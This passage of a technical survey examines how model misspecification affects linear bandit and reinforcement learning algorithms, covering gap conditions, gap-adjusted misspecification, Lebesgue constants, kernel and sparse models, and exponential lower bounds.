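The guarantees so far depend on ε, the largest model error over all actions, but an error on a clearly bad action can make ε large without changing any decision. Suppose a linear model correctly predicts a click rate of 6% for the best article and predicts 3% for an article that nobody clicks on. The second prediction is three percentage points too high, but a site that shows the article with the highest prediction still shows the best one.

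### A gap wider than the amplified error

Let g be the smallest suboptimality gap, which is the difference in expected reward between the best action and the second best. The loss in any round is either zero or at least g, so a learner whose loss is certain to be below g must be choosing the best action. For example, when answers are exact, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the near-optimal design guarantees a loss of at most 0.30, so the learner loses nothing if g is greater than 0.30.

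Zhang, He and colleagues extended this idea to noisy rewards and changing menus in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), where g is the smallest positive gap on any round's menu. They proved that if ε is below about g/√d, logarithms aside, the total regret is of order d²/g with high probability, however many rounds there are. (The expected regret can still grow like log n.)

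Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, changes LinUCB in one respect. It chooses an action x in the usual way, but it uses the reward for regression only if the uncertainty √(xᵀG⁻¹x) is at least a threshold Γ of order g/√d. The matrix G covers only the rounds it has kept. The proof has four steps:

1. By the elliptic potential lemma, the algorithm keeps at most about d/Γ² rounds, which is of order d²/g². Call this number N.
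2. Model error can shift a prediction by at most ε√N times the action's uncertainty. In unmodified LinUCB this factor is ε√t, which eventually outgrows β. Here N stops growing, and ε√N is at most of order √d, so a fixed β of that order is enough.
3. In a round that the algorithm discards, the loss is at most 2ε + 2βΓ. The constants make this less than g, so the loss is zero.
4. In the rounds it keeps, the usual analysis gives a total regret of order d²/g.

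DS-OFUL needs g as an input. Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB achieves the same order without being given g or ε, because it already sorts rounds into levels by uncertainty, and one of these levels has roughly the right threshold. SupLinUCB's constants are much larger, since it also has to collect data for the other levels.

For larger ε, the search for a single rewarding article again gives a lower bound. If ε is at least 3g√(8 log(k)/(d − 1)), there are problems on which any algorithm loses about g per round until the number of rounds is comparable to k. Both thresholds shrink like 1/√d, but they can differ widely. For 801 features and a million articles, g/√d is 0.035g, while the lower bound starts at ε = 1.1g. With an error that large, even the informed chooser may pick the wrong article, because it can lose 2ε.

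### What the experiments found

The synthetic experiment had 100 fixed actions with 16 random features. The model error was 0.02 in a random direction for each action, the smallest gap was about 0.18, and the noise had scale one. Each algorithm ran eight times, for 10,000 rounds each time.

| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in last 1,000 rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFUL | 405 ± 77 | 4.9 | 15 seconds |
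| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.02 | 327 ± 68 | 0 | 9 seconds |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.05 | 236 ± 40 | 0 | 6 seconds |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.08 | 412 ± 567 | 22.4 | 6 seconds |
| LinUCB with the enlarged bonus | 433 ± 64 | 1.8 | over 7 hours |
| Robust Linear Bandit | 832 ± 880 | 42.6 | 13 seconds |
| SupLinUCB | 748 ± 330 | 0 | 32 seconds |

The best threshold, 0.05, is close to g/√d = 0.045. When the threshold is too high, DS-OFUL sometimes discards data it needs, which explains the large spread at 0.08. But OFUL also does well here, losing about 0.005 per round by the end, a quarter of ε, so the experiment doesn't show it failing because of model error. DS-OFUL may simply have stopped exploring sooner, and a comparison on exactly linear rewards would have helped settle this.

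The theorem is also far too weak to explain these numbers. With a failure probability of 1%, its constants require ε to be below about 0.00007 in this setting, which is about 1/300 of the experiment's 0.02. Even then, its bound on the total regret is about 8 billion.

The second experiment used Asirra, a set of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. In each round the learner saw one of each and earned 1 for choosing the cat, so g was 1. A pretrained neural network supplied 512 features. To control ε, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear function to all the labels and kept only the pictures on which its error was at most ε, which left 15% of them for ε = 0.01. Over a million rounds at that level, DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 eventually did better than OFUL, while SupLinUCB's regret was much higher but stopped growing. For ε = 0.5, no threshold worked comparably well, although the fitted function still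 separates cats from dogs. This fits the theory, but the pictures added at ε = 0.5 are also the hardest to classify, and filtering pictures this way requires already knowing the labels.

When there are many actions, the smallest gap is likely to be tiny. Among a million articles, the second best is probably almost as good as the best, so confusing the two loses very little reward. Yet the tiny gap makes the bound of order d²/g useless and the condition on ε nearly impossible to meet.

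### Errors in proportion to the gap

Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, proposed a condition that treats each action separately. On a fixed menu, it requires a weight vector θ and a fraction q below 1 such that, for every action a,

|μ(a) − ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩| ≤ q · (μ(a*) − μ(a)).

This condition is called gap-adjusted misspecification. If the best article has a click rate of 6% and q is 0.25, the model may predict anything between 1% and 3% for an article with a rate of 2%. For an article with a rate of 5.9%, the error can be at most 0.025 percentage points, and for the best article it must be zero. The linear function therefore always gives the best action the highest value, so someone who knew the function would lose nothing by using it to choose.

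A weaker version allows the linear function to be off by the same amount everywhere, which the learner can correct by adding a constant feature. If every error is at most ε and ε is below g/2, the weaker version holds with q = 2ε/g. On a fixed menu, this version therefore includes the condition on the smallest gap as a special case, but also allows large errors on bad actions.

Liu, Yin and Wang proved that LinUCB has regret of order d√n/(1 − q), up to logarithms, if q is small enough. The algorithm doesn't require q as an input, and its β is only a constant factor larger than usual. The proof bounds the effect of model error in terms of the regret itself.

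1. Suppose θ lies in the confidence ellipsoid. Then the linear value of the chosen action is at most two bonuses below the best. The true loss can exceed this difference only by the model error on the chosen action, which is at most q·r_t. Hence r_t ≤ 2 · bonus + q·r_t, and so r_t ≤ 2 · bonus/(1 − q).
2. Model error also moves the estimate away from θ. The proof bounds the square of this shift, measured in the same way as the ellipsoid, by d times the sum of the squared errors on past choices. By the gap condition, this is at most dq² Σ r_s².
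3. Step 1 bounds the past losses r_s by past bonuses, and the elliptic potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared bonuses. The squared shift is therefore at most of order q²d² log(n) · β². If q is small, this is less than half of β², so a slightly larger ellipsoid still contains θ, and the argument can continue to the next round.

If q were too large, β would have to grow by some factor in every round to keep θ inside, and the bound would be useless. When features, weights and noise all have scale one, the theorem requires

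q < 1 / ( 8d √log(1 + n/d) ).

This condition is very strict. For d = 20 and a million rounds, q must be below 0.0019. If an article is four percentage points worse than the best, the model's error for that article must be below 0.008 percentage points. Liu, Yin and Wang point out that 1/√(log n) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of error in most practical cases. But 0.19 leaves out the factor 8d. With that factor included, the limit for d = 20 and a trillion rounds is 0.0013.

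Part of this strictness comes from the proof. The factor d in step 2 is unnecessary, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that gave ε√t for LinUCB bounds the squared shift by the sum of squared errors alone. Without this factor, the remaining steps work for q up to order 1/√(d log n), or about 0.008 in the example with d = 20 and a million rounds.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) removes the dependence on n by using phased elimination with a tolerance four times as wide. It requires q ≤ 1/(16√d), which is 0.014 for d = 20. As the algorithm drops bad actions, the remaining ones have smaller gaps, so the condition requires their model errors to be smaller too. If all remaining gaps are at most D, the errors are at most qD, and least squares enlarges them to at most about qD√(2d), a small fraction of D. The algorithm can therefore continue to separate good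 actions from bad ones. The regret is of order √(dn log(kn)), or d log(kn)/g if the smallest gap is g. The algorithm also changes its plan only about log n times, which suits a site that cannot retrain its model after every click.

### Model error as corrupted rewards

In a corrupted bandit, the true rewards are exactly linear, but an adversary alters what the learner observes. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, treat a misspecified problem as a linear one in which the adversary adds the model error Δ(a_t) to each reward. Let C be the total size of these alterations over all rounds. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most A√n + BC when it is given an upper bound on C. Under the gap condition, C is at most q times the regret R. Ignoring small differences between the two ways of counting regret, this gives

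R ≤ A√n + BqR.

If Bq is at most 1/4, R is still of order A√n. This argument works for any algorithm with such a guarantee, and the learner must know A and B but not q. However, B is at least of order d, so the argument works only for q up to order 1/d, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

The factor is d instead of the usual √d because an adversary who can react does more harm than a fixed model error. Let C_∞ be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest alteration the adversary has prepared for any action. If an algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can predict its next action and prepare an alteration for that action only. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues show that every deterministic algorithm then has regret of at least order d√n + dC_∞ in the worst case. Their version of phased elimination draws each action at random from an optimal design and has regret of order d√n + √d·C_∞, up to logarithms.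 A fixed model error corresponds to C_∞ ≤ εn, which gives the usual loss of ε√d per round. Lattimore and colleagues' deterministic version also achieves this loss, because a fixed error doesn't change in response to the learner's plans.

With an algorithm designed for the gap condition, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues also reach q of order 1/√d, and they prove that no algorithm can handle a larger q, up to logarithmic factors. Liu, Yin and Wang had conjectured that some algorithm could handle any q below 1. The search for a single rewarding article is a counterexample. In that problem, the linear model is exactly right about the good article, and its error on any other article is at most √(8 log(k)/d) times that article's gap. For a million articles and 11,000 features, q is about 0.1. An informed chooser would lose nothing, but a learner has to try half of the articles on average because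 it can't tell which one is good.

The reduction also covers some reinforcement learning problems. If transition probabilities are nearly linear in the features, and the total model error along any policy's path is at most q times that policy's loss, learning is efficient for q up to order 1/(dH).

### When every possible fit picks the right action

In *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (final version 2026), Banerjee and Gopalan study the reward vectors for which least squares ranks the best action first, regardless of how often the learner has sampled each action. They call the set of these vectors the robust observation region and impose no limit on the size of the errors.

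An example with three actions and one feature shows how this can happen:

| Action | Feature | True reward | Weight that fits it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The best linear function has weight 10/3 and is off by 5.67 on actions 2 and 3, so ε is 5.67, while the smallest gap is 1. The gap-adjusted condition fails because the error on action 3 is more than five times its gap. Yet a least-squares fit to noiseless data is always a weighted average of the three numbers in the last column, so the estimated weight lies between 0.5 and 9. Any positive weight predicts the highest reward for action 1, which is the best action. If the reward of action 3 is raised to 9.99, ε is more than 600 times the smallest gap, and the learner still chooses action 1.

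This example is robust partly because there is little to learn. With one positive feature per action, the data can affect the ranking of the actions only through the sign of the weight, and action 2 can never have the highest prediction. The model also happens to give the right action the highest prediction from the start.

With d features, the test finds the weights that exactly fit the rewards of each set of d actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent. The reward vector is in the robust region if and only if all these weight vectors rank the best action a* first. The test is sufficient because every weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact fits, and an average of weight vectors that all rank a* first also ranks a* first. For a contextual bandit, each exact fit must pick the best action in every context. The two-dimensional example in which LinUCB fails does not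 pass this test, because an exact fit to its two short actions gives the weights (−1/2, 1/2), which rank the zero action above (2, 1).

If the reward vector lies strictly inside the region, LinUCB has regret of order d√n. A simpler method called ε-greedy has regret of order √n. In round t it chooses an action at random with probability 1/√t, and otherwise takes the one with the highest prediction. (The ε in its name is this probability, not the model error.)

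The proof for ε-greedy relies on the average observed reward of every action coming within a margin δ of its true value, where δ depends on how far inside the region the reward vector lies. With 100 actions and δ = 0.05, its bound on the probability of a wrong greedy choice stays above 1 for about 45 billion rounds. The proof also requires enough samples of every action, which features are supposed to make unnecessary.

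### From one decision to several

An earlier, longer version of *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2024) applies the same idea to fitted Q-iteration, a method for problems with several steps. The method uses data from a fixed policy and works backwards from the last step, each time fitting a function to the observed reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state. The result requires that if the fit for the next step ranks the best action first in every state, the fit for the current step does too, and that this remains true when the frequencies in the data change slightly. Fitted Q-iteration then finds an optimal policy with high probability after enough episodes, however large the errors in the predicted values.

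This condition is harder to satisfy than the one for bandits, because the size of the predictions for one step affects the ranking of actions in the step before. Banerjee and Gopalan give a two-step example with a nonlinear function class that keeps values in the right order but shrinks the differences between them. Suppose it shrinks them to a tenth, and one first action leads to a state worth 10 more than the other does. That action is better as long as it gives up less than 10 in immediate reward. The final step is robust to almost any error, but fitted Q-iteration estimates the better state's advantage as only 1, so it chooses the wrong first action when the reward given up is between 1 and 10.

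### What a learner could check in advance

Features alone do not determine whether any of these conditions holds. The smallest gap may be known from the task, as in the cats and dogs example, and a learner that builds its own approximation may know ε. But checking the gap-adjusted condition requires knowing the best reward, and checking the robust region requires knowing all the rewards. Even with all rewards known, the test for the robust region is often impractical. In the synthetic experiment with 100 actions and 16 features, it would require up to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ exact fits.

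A long menu is also unlikely to pass the test. If two nearly identical articles have small errors of opposite sign, a model that fits both exactly can be very wrong about other articles, and one such fit is enough to fail. Failing the test does not mean a learner will do badly. If action 2 in the three-action example had a reward of −1, a learner that had tried only this action would estimate a negative weight and choose action 3 next. Action 3's reward of 9 would soon make the estimated weight positive, and the learner would switch to action 1. LinUCB, SupLinUCB and ε-greedy can all run without any check, so a site can benefit from a favourable problem even if it can't recognise it beforehand.

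These results are consistent with the worst-case lower bound of order ε√d, because the bound's hard examples violate all three conditions. If the single good article has reward g, the features that hide it have an ε of about g√(8 log(k)/d), which is above g/√d. The fraction q is √(8 log(k)/d), which is above 1/√d. An exact fit to any d articles with zero reward has only zero weights, so it does not rank the good article above the rest.

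## How the choice of features changes the amplification

The factor √d is a worst case over features. Features that only sort articles into groups barely enlarge a model error, while features set by coin tosses come close to the worst case. Two quantities measure this difference. Both depend only on the features and the choice of queries, so a learner could in principle compute them before seeing any rewards.

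### The best possible estimate from q queries

Let Φ be the table with one row of features for each action. Lattimore and colleagues define

λ_q(Φ) = min over C of max over v of ( max over all a of |⟨v, φ(a)⟩| ) / ( max over a in C of |⟨v, φ(a)⟩| ),

where C is a set of q actions and v is any nonzero weight vector. For the best choice of q queries, λ_q is the largest factor by which a linear function can be bigger somewhere on the menu than on the queried actions. If answers are exact, q queries are enough to estimate every reward to within any tolerance above ε(1 + 2λ_q). No learner limited to q queries can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ_q).

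The learner reaches the upper bound by querying the best set C and choosing weights that match every answer to within ε, as in the earlier alternative to least squares. The predictions from these weights differ from those of θ by at most 2ε on C, and therefore by at most 2ελ_q on the whole menu.

For the lower bound, suppose that every answer is 0. The learner's queries then follow a fixed plan and form some set C. By the definition of λ_q, there is a linear function that stays between −ε and ε on C but reaches ελ_q at another action b. Model error can cancel this function on C and add another ε at b, so the reward of b could be ε(1 + λ_q). Reversing all signs leaves the answers at 0 but makes the reward of b −ε(1 + λ_q). Any estimate of this reward is wrong by at least ε(1 + λ_q) in one of the two cases.

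The menu with 100 pure articles and the mixed vectors u and −u shows how quickly λ_q can change. With 100 queries, the best choice is to query each pure article once, which gives λ_100 = 10. Least squares then guarantees an error of at most 11ε, and no learner can guarantee less. Adding one query of u reduces λ_101 to 1, and the learner can estimate every reward to within about 3ε.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate at most doubles the error, so λ_q also gives an upper bound on the loss. Lattimore and colleagues have no matching lower bound for this easier task. The definition is also impractical to use directly, because finding the best C by brute force requires checking every set of q actions.

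### The Lebesgue constant of least squares

Often the learner does not choose its data and simply fits a large data set in which actions occur with frequencies ρ. The relevant quantity is then much easier to compute. The derivation of √d first bounded the effect of model error on the prediction for b by ε Σ_a ρ(a)|w(a)|, where w(a) is the pull of action a, and then replaced this sum by the square root of the leverage. *Beyond Least Squares* keeps the sum and takes its largest value over all actions:

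Λ = max over b of Σ_a ρ(a) |w(a)|.

The Lebesgue constant Λ is the largest prediction that least squares can produce from unlimited data when all true rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the model error is ε, least squares with unlimited data predicts every reward to within (1 + Λ)ε.

No method that minimises average squared error can do much better, whatever the features. With unlimited data, all such methods produce the same fit on the same features. For some rewards between −1 and 1, this fit reaches Λ at some action, where it is off by at least Λ − 1. The linear function that is zero everywhere is never off by more than 1, so ε is at most 1. The fit's largest error is therefore at least Λ − 1 times ε.

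Suppose the news site must choose the time of day at which to send a newsletter. Its Fourier features are a constant and the sine and cosine waves that repeat 1, 2, …, 100 times a day, 201 features in all. With data spread evenly over the day, every time has a leverage of 201, which is the lowest possible worst case. The general bound on the amplification is thus √201, or 14.2. But if t is the distance between two times, measured as an angle, the pull is

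sin(100.5 t) / sin(t/2).

This function equals 201 at t = 0, then changes sign about every seven minutes and shrinks in magnitude farther from 0. Its root mean square is 14.2, but its average absolute value is only 3.1. Choosing the time with the highest prediction therefore loses at most 8.3ε, whereas a bound based on √d would give 30ε.

For other sets of 201 features, the constant ranges from 1 to more than 20:

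| Features | Distribution of the data | Lebesgue constant |
|---|---|---|
| Membership in one of 201 groups | Any that covers all groups | 1 |
| Fourier | Even | 3.1 |
| Polynomials on an interval | Denser towards the ends | 3.4 |
| Coin tosses | Even, over a very long menu | about 11 |
| Polynomials on an interval | Even | about 23 |

(*Beyond Least Squares* gives order d for polynomials with evenly spread data. That is the bound from leverage, which reaches d² at the ends of the interval. The constant itself is only about 1.6√d.)

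The two rows for polynomials show how much the amplification depends on the data. Substituting x = cos t turns polynomials into cosine waves, so data spread evenly in t make polynomials behave like Fourier features. But a learner that fits 21 polynomial features to 21 points equally spaced in x can enlarge an error about 11,000 times.

A low constant may rise if the data change. If the busiest time of day has four times as many observations as the quietest, the guarantee for Fourier features weakens from 3.1 to 12.6, close to the general bound. The abstract of *Beyond Least Squares* suggests that the Lebesgue constant explains why Fourier features tend to work better than polynomials in reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but data in reinforcement learning are rarely spread evenly, and the paper's simulation only fits curves to synthetic data.

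Phased elimination benefits from good features automatically, because it does not use ε. In its analysis, the largest Lebesgue constant of any episode's design can replace √d. But that constant may rise as the algorithm drops actions, because the remaining times of day no longer form a full circle.

### Extra features that the fit uses only in part

*Beyond Least Squares* proposes an estimator called BWR, for "Best Weighted Regularizer". Unlike ridge regression, it shrinks only components outside the original model:

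1. Add auxiliary features to the original d, such as waves of higher frequency, for a total of D.
2. Transform all D features so that they are uncorrelated and equally large on the data.
3. Keep the fitted coefficients of the first d components in full, and multiply each of the others by a number between 0 and 1.
4. Choose these numbers to make the Lebesgue constant as small as possible.

The last step needs no rewards and is a convex problem, so a standard descent method solves it. The error due to the model is then at most ε times (1 + the new constant). Here ε is still the approximation error of the original features, so the auxiliary features need not reduce it.

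Adding extra features that fade out gradually reduces the amplification, because a sharp cut-off causes part of it. With 201 Fourier features, the fit uses frequency 100 in full and leaves out frequency 101. Fading out the next 100 frequencies in equal steps lowers the amplification constant from 3.1 to about 1.4. For polynomials with evenly spread data, doubling the number of features in this way keeps the constant below a fixed number, however large d is. For ordinary least squares in the same setting, *Beyond Least Squares* constructs a reward function for which ε goes to zero as the degree rises, while the error of the fit grows without limit.

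This is consistent with the lower bound of order ε√d, which applies to the worst features. With one auxiliary feature for every action, the fit would compute a separate average for each action and would not amplify the approximation error, but the learner would have to sample every action. BWR's error from noise grows with D, so BWR helps only when a moderate number of extra features is enough. Its guarantee also assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whereas a bandit algorithm's data distribution changes as it chooses good actions more often.

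### Models that work cell by cell

With local features, an observation affects predictions only within a small cell. Suppose the site divides the combinations of reader's age and time of day into 1,000 cells and fits a plane in each, with an intercept and two slopes. This linear model has 3,000 features, so √d is about 55. But each prediction depends only on data from its own cell, where the model has three features. With an optimal design in every cell, the amplification is therefore at most √3, or about 1.7.

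According to Maran and Szepesvári, a 2024 paper by Maran, Metelli and colleagues on reinforcement learning with continuous states removed the factor √d for locally linear features. Wavelets (made of short waves) and splines (made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces) behave similarly. Their Lebesgue constants do not grow with the number of features when the data are evenly spread.

The learner still has to sample every cell, so the number of queries grows with d as before. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten divisions per input, three inputs give 1,000 cells and ten inputs give ten billion. Local features therefore suit problems with a few meaningful inputs better than problems such as a catalogue whose items are described by hundreds of neural network outputs.

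### Kernel models

A kernel measures how similar two actions are. It corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features, each with an eigenvalue μ_i that determines how freely the model can use it. The factor √d would be infinite, so theorists replace d with the number of features that matter for a given amount of data. For data from a fixed distribution and a penalty τ, this is the effective dimension, Σ_i μ_i/(τ + μ_i). For a learner that chooses its own actions, it is the information gain γ_n, which measures how much n observations can reveal about the reward function. The error ε here is the largest gap between the true rewards and some function of moderate norm in the kernel model.

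Bogunovic and Krause proved in 2021 that an optimistic algorithm with an enlarged bonus has regret of order

γ_n√n + εn√γ_n,

up to logarithms. Linear models are a special case with γ_n of about d, so no algorithm can remove the factor √γ_n for every kernel. In 2026, Maran and Szepesvári identified kernels for which it is avoidable.

Their first result is for data from a fixed distribution. Kernel ridge regression multiplies the i-th component of the fit by h_i = μ_i/(τ + μ_i). If B_i is the Lebesgue constant of the first i features, the amplification is at most

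h_1 B_1 + Σ_i |h_{i+1} − h_i| B_i.

When the eigenvalues never increase, h_i falls steadily to zero, and its changes add up to at most 1. If the B_i also grow only logarithmically, as they do for Fourier features, the amplification is of order log(1/τ). BWR gets the same benefit by fading out frequencies gradually. This growth condition on the B_i does not hold automatically for common kernels on a bounded domain, but it does for their periodic versions.

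For m inputs, Maran and Szepesvári multiply m such kernels and obtain a factor of order log^(2m−1)(1/τ). With three inputs and τ equal to one millionth, that is about 500,000. If the kernel never exceeds 1, the effective dimension is at most a million and its square root is at most 1,000, so the older bound is better in this case.

A small effective dimension does not by itself keep the amplification small. In Maran and Szepesvári's counterexample, nearly all eigenvalues are zero. Only those at or next to powers of two can be positive, and a coin toss decides whether each one is. Waves at such widely spaced frequencies behave much like independent coin tosses, and the amplification repeatedly reaches the order of the square root of the effective dimension as τ shrinks. Filling in the gaps would smooth the sequence h_i but make the effective dimension exponentially large. No other kernel with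 the same features avoids both problems while keeping the norms of functions comparable. If the i-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times i^(−s), however, the learner can avoid both by replacing each eigenvalue with the largest one from that point on, which makes the eigenvalues non-increasing without increasing any function's norm.

The second result concerns regret, where the data no longer come from a fixed distribution. Maran and Szepesvári adapt an existing algorithm that divides the space of actions as it learns:

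1. Fit a separate kernel regression in each region, starting with a single region.
2. Add a bonus to each prediction. The part for model error is ε√N times the prediction's uncertainty, where N counts only the observations in that region.
3. Choose the action with the highest total over all regions.
4. When a region of side length r has r^(−α) observations, halve it along every input, which gives 2^m new regions.

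The number α describes how quickly the kernel simplifies on small regions. The assumptions are that on a cube of side r the i-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times r^α i^(−s), and that the features stay bounded there. Matérn kernels, a common family with an adjustable smoothness ν, satisfy both with α = 2ν. The splitting rule keeps the information gain inside each region down to a logarithm, so model error has almost no dimensions in which to grow. The regret is of order

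√(γ_n n) + εn,

again up to logarithms. The algorithm needs to know ε.

For a Matérn kernel with three inputs and ν = 1.5, γ_n grows roughly like √n. The first term of the older bound is therefore of order n, which makes the bound useless even when ε is zero, while the first term of the new bound is of order n^0.75. The improvement in the model-error term is less clear. After a million rounds, the new bound removes a factor √γ_n of about 32 but has a factor log(n)^1.5 of about 51. If we ignore constants and the older bound's own logarithms, the new term is smaller only after about 25 million rounds. Maran and Szepesvári leave open which assumptions are necessary for the online result.

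### When only a few features matter

*Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* shows that a learner can get a loss of order ε, with no factor of √d, when only s of the reward model's d features have nonzero weights, even if the learner doesn't know which ones. The method assumes that queries return exact answers. The learner lists every set of s features and combines each with a fine grid of possible weights to form candidate models. Whenever two candidates disagree about an action's reward by more than a few ε, the learner queries that action, and the answer rules out at least one of them. The candidates that remain all predict every reward to within a few ε.

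Each query removes a candidate, so the number of queries is at most the number of candidates,

(4/ε + 1)^s · (d choose s),

which is roughly (d/ε)^s. For fixed s this is polynomial in d, whereas general features can require exponentially many queries. It is still a very large number. With d = 100, s = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is about 800 million, so on a menu of a million articles it is far cheaper to try them all.

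A second algorithm is more practical. For each set of s features, it queries a near-optimal design and fits the weights by least squares, which leaves one candidate per set. It then eliminates candidates as before. In the same example, it needs roughly 70,000 queries and guarantees a loss of at most 18ε. The near-optimal design on all 100 features guarantees about 30ε with 627 queries. Using the knowledge that two features matter, without knowing which two, lowers the guaranteed loss by about 40% but takes more than a hundred times as many queries.

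The lower bound again hides one rewarding article behind nearly orthogonal features, but now each feature vector has at most s nonzero entries. If d is large enough compared with s, a learner that wants a loss of at most Δ needs at least on the order of

exp( c · s · ε/Δ )

queries for some constant c. For a loss proportional to ε, this is exponential in s instead of d. The paper calls its upper bound nearly tight, but the constants leave a wide gap. The proof gives a c of about 1/8, so for s = 10 the lower bound is below four queries. The number of ways to choose 10 features out of 100 is already 1.7 × 10¹³.

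The published version of *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* also reports a loss of order sε with polynomially many queries when the features are "good". In the detailed theorem, this means that log k is at most about ε²s⁴, where k is the number of actions. The algorithm compresses the d features to p random combinations, with p of order log(k)/v², which changes each linear prediction by at most 2v. It then applies a near-optimal design to the compressed features.

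The proof wrongly treats the compressed model's error as ε, although compression can raise it to ε + 2v. Least squares can enlarge the additional error by √p, and v√p is of order √(log k), which exceeds the range of the rewards. The theorem also contradicts the requirement of k/2 queries to find a single rewarding article. If the theorem held, the algorithm, which never uses sparsity, would find that article in far fewer queries when ε is small. The claim about "good" features is therefore unsupported, but this does not affect the two elimination algorithms or the lower bound.

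### When more features make the guarantee worse

A larger model has a smaller ε, but the amplification factor may grow faster than ε shrinks. Suppose the site increases its features from 201 to 801 and ε falls from 0.010 to 0.006. With exact answers and an optimal design, the guarantees are:

| Features | ε | Loss at most, for any features | Loss at most, for Fourier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.083 |
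| 801 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.056 |

For general features, the larger model has the weaker guarantee although it is closer to the truth. Quadrupling the number of features improves the guarantee only if ε falls by about half or more. For Fourier features, it raises the amplification factor only from 3.1 to 3.7, so a much smaller reduction in ε is enough. A site with a finite menu can check which case applies by computing the Lebesgue constant of each set of features on its own data, multiplying it by that set's ε, and comparing the results.

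Maran and Szepesvári consider a learner that keeps adding features forever. If ε shrinks only like 1/√d, then ε√d does not go to zero, and a version of phased elimination that widens its tolerance by this amount may keep sampling mediocre actions however many features it has. With polynomial features, the reward 1 − √|x| on the interval from −1 to 1 has an ε of order 1/√d. Maran and Szepesvári instead use the reward 1 − √x on the interval from 0 to 1, which does not work as an example because its ε falls like 1/d.

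The problem in this corrected example is the learner's tolerance. An algorithm that ignores the polynomials and divides the interval into small cells has an average loss that tends to zero. Even with polynomials, well-placed queries keep the actual amplification logarithmic as long as the learner can still query the whole interval, so a tolerance of ε√d is much wider than necessary. Maran and Szepesvári pose the general question as an open problem, asking whether there is a growing sequence of features for which every algorithm with the usual guarantee fails on some reward function, meaning that ε goes to zero but the loss per round does not.

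## Sequential decisions with nearly linear values

A bandit learner with few actions can try them all. In reinforcement learning, trying every sequence of actions can be impractical even with two actions per state, because 29 consecutive choices allow 537 million sequences. Du and colleagues built their hard examples on this fact.

### A tree with one rewarding leaf

Suppose that during a reader's visit the news site repeatedly chooses between two articles, and that the state is the sequence of articles shown so far. The states then form a binary tree with levels 0 to H − 1 and 2^h states on level h. Each action leads deterministically to its own state on the next level. A visit earns 1 if it ends in one particular state on the last level, perhaps because the reader subscribes, and 0 otherwise.

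Each trajectory runs from the first level to the last and tests one of the 2^(H−1) final states. To return a policy that earns at least 1/2, the learner must in effect have found the rewarding state. This is the same problem as finding the single rewarding article, so succeeding with probability 0.9 takes at least 0.9 · 2^(H−1) trajectories in the worst case.

Each state s gets one of the nearly orthogonal vectors from the bandit problem, p(s), which here has d/2 entries. The feature vector for going left in s is p(s) followed by d/2 zeros, and the one for going right is d/2 zeros followed by p(s).

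These features fit the action-value function of every policy, not only the best one. On each level, a single state-action pair lies on the path to the reward. At any other pair on that level, Q^π is zero for every policy π, because no later choice can reach the reward. At the pair on the path, Q^π is the probability q that π makes all the remaining choices correctly. Let the weight vector for this level be q times the features of the pair on the path. Then:

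- for the pair on the path, the prediction is q, which is exact;
- for any pair with the opposite action, the prediction is 0, also exact, because the two feature vectors have no nonzero entry in common;
- for a different state with the same action, the prediction lies between −ε and ε, and the true value is 0.

The theorem covers any algorithm that returns a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9. If |S| is the number of states, such an algorithm needs at least on the order of

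min{ |S|, 2^H, exp(dε²/16) }

trajectories. The last term is there because d features can serve only a limited number of levels. The proof needs d to be at least 2⌈8H ln 2/ε²⌉, or about 11H/ε², and with fewer features the tree has to be shorter. With m actions per state, 2^H becomes m^H. In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.

For example, let H = 30, ε = 0.1 and d = 48,000. The exponential term is e³⁰, or about 10¹³, and the other two are about 1.07 billion. With the constant from the proof, the learner needs 483 million trajectories. The construction needs only d ≥ 33,272, and giving each state-action pair its own nearly orthogonal vector would lower this minimum to about 16,100.

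These are still very large numbers of features for a model that may be off by a tenth of the total reward. With d still at 48,000, the exponential term drops to about 1,800 at ε = 0.05 and to 15 at ε = 0.03. Keeping the bound at a billion with ε = 0.01 would require d to be 3.3 million. With the 512 neural network features from the experiment on cats and dogs, and ε = 0.1, the term is 1.4, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

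The example also proves only modest amplification. Someone who knew the weights for the best policy would lose nothing, because along the path those weights predict 1 for the right action and 0 for the other. A learner with fewer than 483 million trajectories cannot guarantee a loss of at most 1/2, but that is only five times ε, a much smaller factor than √d, which is 219. The tree is therefore better evidence about the number of samples than about the size of the loss. It shows that two actions per state are enough to make a search exponentially long, even with features that look accurate for every policy.

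### Why the learner cannot find the reward

The bound holds even if the learner knows the whole tree and all the features, and lacks only the location of the reward. The difficulty therefore cannot come from having to explore an unknown environment, which is the usual explanation for why reinforcement learning is hard. A generative model does not help either. It lets the learner jump straight to the second-to-last level, but each query there still tests only one final state.

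Learning from data is not the problem either, since a low average error on a fixed distribution takes only polynomially many samples, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the tree, predicting zero everywhere is enough. The last level where the site makes a choice has 537 million pairs, and this prediction is wrong for just one of them. Its mean squared error under the uniform distribution is two billionths, but it is useless for choosing actions because it gives them all the same value.

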